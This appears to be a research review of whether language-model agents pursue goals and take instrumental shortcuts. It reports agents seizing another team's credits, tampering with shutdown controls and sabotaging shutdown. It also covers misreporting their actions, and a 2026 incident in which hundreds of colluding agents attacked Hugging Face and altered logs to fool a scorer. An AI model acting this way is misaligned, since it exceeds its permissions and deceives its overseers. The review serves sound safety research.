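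*What's the Plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models, but steering could do this without planning, by changing the information a model retrieves from earlier text. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter test, in which the same representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an" instead of "a". Some models passed in simple cases like this. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

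These results give only weak support to the convergence claim. In Ma and Rui's study, probes could read more information at the line break in the larger models of each family, but whether a model used that information did not depend on size in any simple way. Gemma-3-27B used it, while a Llama model more than twice as large did not. The patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so they may have missed planning that shows up with other couplets.

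### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on a task that, unlike rhyming, involves acting in an environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a map made of text symbols and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The 300 maps ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model attempted each map ten times.

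The model's moves agreed with an optimal policy 97.3% of the time on the smallest maps and 78.7% on the largest. The rate was 100% on maps with no internal walls and 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating the maps, reflecting them, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was apparently responding to the layout of the task and not following a habit such as preferring to move right.

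In a further set of maps, they added a key. The prompt explained that keys open locked doors.

| Map | Attempts that reached the goal | Attempts that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| No door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| No door, two equally short routes, key on one of them | 71.4% | 67.3% |

When the key was necessary, the model fetched and used it almost without error. But it also fetched the key in 17% of attempts when there was nothing to open, and 75% of its non-optimal moves on those maps were towards the key. On the maps with two routes, it reached the goal slightly less often than on identical maps without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). A model that fetches a useless key resembles an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress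 in games, and that this association sometimes interferes with the goal in the prompt.

Before the model began to reason, a probe could identify the contents of about 70% of the maze's squares from the model's activations. The probe tended to place the agent and the goal near their true positions rather than exactly on them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were optimal on the map the probe recovered. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This evidence is only suggestive, because with four possible moves, a wrong move will often be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the real map predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did.

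A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the model reasoned, the probe predicted the first move better (66.5%) but long sequences worse, and the map also became harder to read. By then the model had worked out its next move in writing, so the later moves and the map may have been less useful to it.

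The interventions were much less successful. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of maps that required different moves and copied activations from one run to the other. Copying them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them in all layers at once always did, but doing this for the symbols that make up the map is close to giving the model a different map. It is therefore uncertain whether the map and plan that the probes recovered affect what the model does. The information may be spread across many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or the probes may have picked up information the model does not use, as they did at the line break in most of Ma and Rui's models.

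### Willingness and ability

Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the map until the agent came near them. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the more powerful GPT-5.1 then retraced their steps and headed for dead ends they had already seen. We cannot tell from this behaviour alone, or from the maximum entropy measure, whether a model is unable to find the goal or is not using the abilities it has.

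Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate goal-directedness from capability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test the model on the parts of a task, use the results to estimate how well it could do the whole task, and compare this estimate with how well it actually does. Suppose a model can weigh a parcel accurately when asked to do only that. If it is asked to find the heaviest of ten parcels but weighs only three and guesses, it does worse than its abilities allow, and the shortfall lowers its goal-directedness score. A model with a faulty scale might also choose the wrong parcel, but it would lose nothing on this measure if it weighed all ten.

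Everitt and colleagues gave models tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans, and found that most models were not fully goal-directed. Combining several skills is itself a skill, so a model that loses track of its notes partway through a task may look unwilling to finish when it lacks the ability. The measure also covers only goals the model is given, so a low score could mean that it lacks persistence or that it has some other aim.

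### From a plan to a lasting goal

Forecasts like Omohundro's, in which a chess robot resists being turned off, require a goal that persists outside the task. The Sokoban network has only one kind of task, so we can't tell from its plans whether it would keep the same goal in another. GPT-OSS-20B heads for a certain square because that is its goal in the prompt, and a different prompt could send it somewhere else. The same map can be used for many goals, as can the world models in Richens and colleagues' theorem.

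To show that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would have to find one represented outcome that affects its choices across many tasks, including some whose instructions do not mention it. Fetching the useless key is weak evidence that the model brings something to a task from its training. But this looks more like a habit than a goal, since it achieved nothing and sometimes made the model less likely to finish.

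The evidence does not show that language models lack such goals either. Most of these experiments used small networks or simple tasks, and a model that reasons in writing can keep much of its plan in the text, so probing its activations at one moment may miss the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that their Sokoban network pursues a goal internally, but they consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents do.

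## How AI agents err and when they take instrumental shortcuts

An agent's mistakes can be evidence about its goals. A delivery robot that leaves parcels at wrong addresses all over town is probably just unreliable, but if every misdelivered parcel ends up in the same garage, the robot may be pursuing a goal its owner did not intend.

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent things behave less as if they had a single goal, close to the opposite of the convergence claim. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how consistently they pursued goals. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. This is weak evidence, because people may find it harder to recognise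 the goals of a clever animal than those of a simple one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, looked for the effect in the errors of language models instead.

### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how much the individual answers differ from their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

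error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For a set of questions, they add up the variances and the errors before dividing.

Suppose we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the target is 1. A model that is wrong half the time averages 0.5. Its bias² is 0.25, and so is its variance, since each score is 0.5 from the average.

| How often the model is wrong | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
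|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On a single question like this, error-incoherence rises as the model improves. Over many questions it doesn't always rise, because a model may get some of them wrong every time, but a better model can still have higher error-incoherence. For example, suppose one model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.15 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.75. A second model has an error of 0.08, of which 0.07 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.875, even though its bias² is a fifth of the first model's and its variance is less than half.

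Hägele and colleagues point this out themselves. They chose a ratio because they wanted to know what kind of errors a model makes, regardless of how many it makes. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula based on logarithms, and they found similar results with a version based on squares.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open model family Qwen3, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software that then had to pass automatic tests, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

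In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that made the models reason longer or take more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about disconnection.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty rather than length could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the *same* question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. But when they raised the limit on how long a model could reason, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

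A critic on the online forum LessWrong suggested that the pattern comes from the questions instead. A short argument may support only one or two of the four options, while a long one could make any of them look plausible. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model was reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took to answer them. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. They concluded that size alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence.

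Averaging multiple attempts by o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but did not change bias. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't average that action with other attempts.

### A network that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate a short optimisation program. The program looked for the lowest point of a mathematical surface shaped like a long, narrow valley by always stepping in the steepest downhill direction. Each network read its current position as a string of digits and predicted the program's next step. After training, it followed its own predictions, so an early mistake affected every later step.

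As the networks got larger, they came closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same were true of future AI agents, they would be more likely to pursue the right goal unreliably than to pursue a wrong one consistently.

The small networks kept getting stuck partway down the valley, which counts as bias because they consistently ended up in the wrong place, but they did not have a wrong objective either. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, objects that this kind of bias comes from a lack of ability and so provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems with bad goals. This seems right. The experiment also provides little evidence about the mechanism claim, because a network can copy downhill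 steps without representing the bottom of the valley.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect varied errors. Systems that optimise some fixed quantity are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems whose state changes over time, so a system needs a lot of training to become an optimiser. The LessWrong post replies that systems that can do arithmetic or write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet training produces them. Developers do not pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build agents that can complete long tasks.

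### What varied errors show about goals

According to the same post, "incoherence" suggests much more than the study measured. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would have an error-incoherence close to 1, though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would score 0. Neither score measures coherence in the sense of the expected utility axioms. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion, and the team revised the paper and its summary to clarify that they had measured only the consistency of errors.

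An agent whose errors vary may still have a goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night always wants to get in. Likewise, two failed attempts to repair a program may pass different tests because the agent tried different repairs. A system that behaved well until it had a chance to escape would have low bias in an ordinary test, since its harmful goal would not affect its answers, and its remaining errors could be as varied as those of any other system.

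*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. An agent that forgets its instructions halfway through a task could have the same score as one that remembers them but guesses between two options.

Hägele and colleagues note that the method requires a known right answer, so it is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. They also think that their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing. If developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model may learn to pursue it consistently, and its failures would then be mostly bias. Their prediction that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents therefore applies to goals that nobody trained for, and they still consider the pursuit of badly chosen training goals a danger.

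### Contradictions in newer models

Later models may also be more consistent. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested more recent Claude and ChatGPT models with a different method. They argue that conflicting answers can be harmless when the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and let the models answer in their own words.

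They asked each question 20 times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, so that answers in different groups were ones that no single person could sincerely give. From the share p<sub>k</sub> of answers in each group *k*, they calculated

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>

The quantity e<sup>H</sup> is the effective number of positions a model takes. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree, 2 if they split evenly between two positions, and about 1.2 if one answer contradicts the other 19.

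The Claude and ChatGPT models averaged 1.06 positions. Depending on the model, they took a single position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the models are consistent everywhere, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. They also say that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size when applied to Hägele and colleagues' own data.

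Both sets of results can be true. A model may be unsure of a hard physics question and answer it differently each time, yet always give the same advice in a medical emergency. When forecasting a model's goals, its consistency about what to do is more relevant than its consistency about physics.

Some models did badly on Graham and colleagues' test. Safety researchers sometimes train a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, because this can make it behave badly in other ways too. They then study the model as a stand-in for a dangerous AI. When Graham and colleagues asked one such model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. A model trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography often claimed to be Hitler, but when a user asked "Who am I?", it was just as likely to answer that the *user* was Hitler. These models produce harmful text, but we may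 learn little from them about a system that steadily pursues a harmful goal.

### Shortcuts in office work

To find out why an agent took an action, researchers have to change what the action would achieve and see whether the agent still takes it, because the consistency of the agent's errors does not show why it acted.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models as software agents on seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down as its budget ran out. It could scale down some services and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to finish an analysis before its machine was due to be switched off. It could use the official tools to ask for an extension, or tamper with the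 shutdown controls.

These shortcuts are examples of *instrumental behaviour*, action taken because it helps towards some further goal. Omohundro predicted some of them, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The prompts did not mention the shortcuts, so the agents had to discover them from files and tools. A program detected each shortcut from the final state of the files and services, so the result rarely depended on anyone interpreting the agent's reasoning.

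Each model attempted seven tasks in eight variants, three times per variant, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for any particular model or task.

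The differences between the variants are more informative. Each row below covers 210 runs.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but with existential stakes | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

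Blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. Most agents that took shortcuts had tried the official route first. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 scaled down its services, was still 500 credits short, and took the credits from another team, noting that the finance department could reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished.

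Higher stakes made no difference to how often agents took shortcuts. Where the official route was open, agents finished the task in 98.9% of runs, so a shortcut could hardly improve their chances. Even an agent that cares about outcomes would therefore have little extra reason to take one when success mattered more. Raising the stakes when the official route is blocked would be a more revealing test.

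### Removing the benefit

The two variants with a permitted shortcut directly test consequentialism, because the shortcut helps to finish the task in only one of them. Agents took it in 17 runs when it helped and in 1 when it did not, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The rates should have been about the same if the agents took shortcuts out of habit or because permission sounded like a suggestion.

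The logic resembles that of Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats pressed a lever less once the food it delivered disgusted them. Adams and Dickinson changed the value of the outcome, whereas the experimenters here changed whether the action led to it. A consequentialist agent should respond to either change, but fitting utilities to a model's answers does not test whether the model does.

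This result differs from the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B in Arghal and colleagues' mazes, where the model sometimes fetched a useless key. One possible reason is that a maze with a key in it resembles many games in which keys are useful, whereas few texts describe people taking credits they have no use for.

That possibility also weakens the evidence for the mechanism claim. A model that had learned to imitate sensible office workers would avoid useless shortcuts even if it evaluated nothing. Such imitation becomes harder to distinguish from real prediction as it covers more situations.

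Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues removed the benefit only from permitted shortcuts, so their clearest result does not directly explain why agents take forbidden ones. Blocking the official route gives some evidence about this, but its effect also depends on how easily the agent could get round each block. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, which would not have happened if they had wanted to finish the task no matter what. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck also reduced it to 4.

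The outcome in all these runs was a task the user had assigned. The agents often chose means according to whether they helped with that task, which supports the prediction claim over this range of situations. This isn't evidence that the agents had goals of their own, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models planned strategically against their users. In each run an agent carried out one assigned task, so the experiment doesn't test the power-seeking theorem, which is about how many reward functions favour keeping options open.

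### Instrumental reasoning during training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests the convergence claim by following a single model through its training. The model is OLMo-3, an open language model whose developers have released copies from many stages of training.

They were interested in the last stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this stage, a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. This directly optimises the model for success. If such optimisation generally produces instrumental goals, they should become more common as training proceeds.

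Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 prompts, which described situations such as an impending shutdown or a chance to deceive. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

| Version of OLMo-3 (7 billion parameters) | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
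| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate for a version with 32 billion parameters fell from 35.5% before these last two stages to 22.4% at the end. In the smaller model, training appeared to have made instrumental reasoning more common at step 200 but less common by the end, so testing at only one of these points would have been misleading.

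These results count against the idea that optimising a model for success always makes it more prone to instrumental reasoning. They are weaker evidence against the convergence claim, because gathering resources or avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model when a program is checking its algebra. Training on long tasks in which resources help might have a different effect. The larger model had the higher rate both before and after reinforcement learning, though two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

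The individual percentages are uncertain too. With 76 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from 34% to 58%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, but on only 55% at the peak. The model also only wrote about what it would do. One prompt called for steps "that humans may not immediately notice", which is close to requesting a secret plan. The final version may have become less likely to write such plans without becoming less likely to carry them out.

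### The dispute over shutdown resistance

An unclear prompt can also mislead researchers, as a dispute in 2025 showed. Graham and colleagues recount that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked models to work through a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the program that would have shut them down before they had finished, which looked like self-preservation.

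Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also conclude that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt can explain much of the original behaviour.

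The sabotage has at least three possible interpretations. The model might value staying on for its own sake, it might have disabled the program as a means to its goal of finishing the problems, or it might simply have taken "finish the problems" as the instruction to follow. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is strong evidence against the first interpretation, at least in this experiment, because a model that strongly valued staying on should have resisted however clear the instruction was.

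It does not distinguish the other two so easily. If someone tells an employee to finish a report and also to leave when the building closes, the employee may hide from the security guard to finish. Clearer instructions would prevent this, but the hiding was still a means of finishing the report. Omohundro's chess robot would resist shutdown for the same kind of reason. The new prompt shows that the models' resistance depended on their instructions, but that resistance could still have been instrumental.

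The difference between these interpretations matters for safety because developers can fix an ambiguous prompt by rewriting it, but they can't anticipate every conflict between instructions. An agent that resolves such conflicts by disabling controls could cause harm even if it has no wish to survive.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

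The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had been in much the same position as those in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' blocked variant, because their test tasks were, by accident, impossible to complete as intended. They began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

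The agents had already worked out the answers that the test required, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They could apparently have passed by handing in the answers, but they spent days trying to deceive the scorer about how they had obtained them. This mistake is hard to explain unless their actions depended on what they expected the scorer to do, which is what we should see if the mechanism claim is right.

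The agents' goals are less clear. "Maximise your own score" explains much of the behaviour, but some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, to get information for the others. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have given up little by volunteering. METR also attributes the cooperation to a general inclination to help their peers. Self-preservation is a poor explanation, since some agents ended their own runs while collecting information for the group.

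The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR examined. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about this always concerned fooling the scorer, not people. An investigator who looked only at the altered records might easily have concluded that the agents were hiding their actions from their developers.

Hundreds of agents worked towards one result for days, so the incident does not look like a series of unrelated accidents. It may be an example of the exception that Hägele and colleagues allowed for, in which a model consistently pursues a badly chosen training goal. It would be one if training had rewarded these models for high scores regardless of how they got them, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

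### Selected cases and stated reasons

The 700 agents in the incident are closer to one observation of a group than to 700 observations of individuals, because they ran on a few related models, read the same messages and faced similar tasks. METR found that over 90% of the agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. But these agents had spent those hours among others that were trying to cheat, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent on its own would do the same. At least one agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong page about the report, quotes its reasoning that the activity was malicious.

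People also investigate dramatic failures much more than ordinary ones. Suppose that AI agents fail 100,000 times in a month, and that ten of these failures involve a sustained plan while the rest are muddles. If researchers report only the ten, readers will think that failing agents usually have plans. The incident shows that a group of AI agents can pursue an unauthorised aim for days, but to estimate how often this happens, we would need a sample of failures that weren't chosen for being dramatic.

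Experiments only partly avoid this problem, because researchers choose the situations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed every task to contain a tempting shortcut, so their 5.1% does not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary offices. The comparisons between variants depend less on the choice of tasks, because every variant uses the same ones.

Agents' explanations of their own behaviour can also be unreliable. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, a Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Another said that it had avoided tampering with the shutdown controls, although it had changed them. These statements might be lies, or they might be stock phrases from reports on finished tasks. When Graham and colleagues asked the model trained to write insecure code how it differed from a standard assistant, one of its answers was that it had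 been designed to write romance.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of why it acted than a report it writes afterwards, especially if its next actions match that reasoning. Much of METR's account relies on such reasoning, and OpenAI says it tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure for that reasoning to look good. But an agent can write down a reason that didn't affect its choice, as people sometimes do. There was also so much text that METR had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

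The best way to check an agent's stated reason is to change the circumstances it refers to. If an agent says it is attacking a company to learn about a scorer, we can tell it in advance how the scorer works and see whether it still attacks. METR could not do this with the model mainly responsible for the incident, because OpenAI did not make that model available for questioning.
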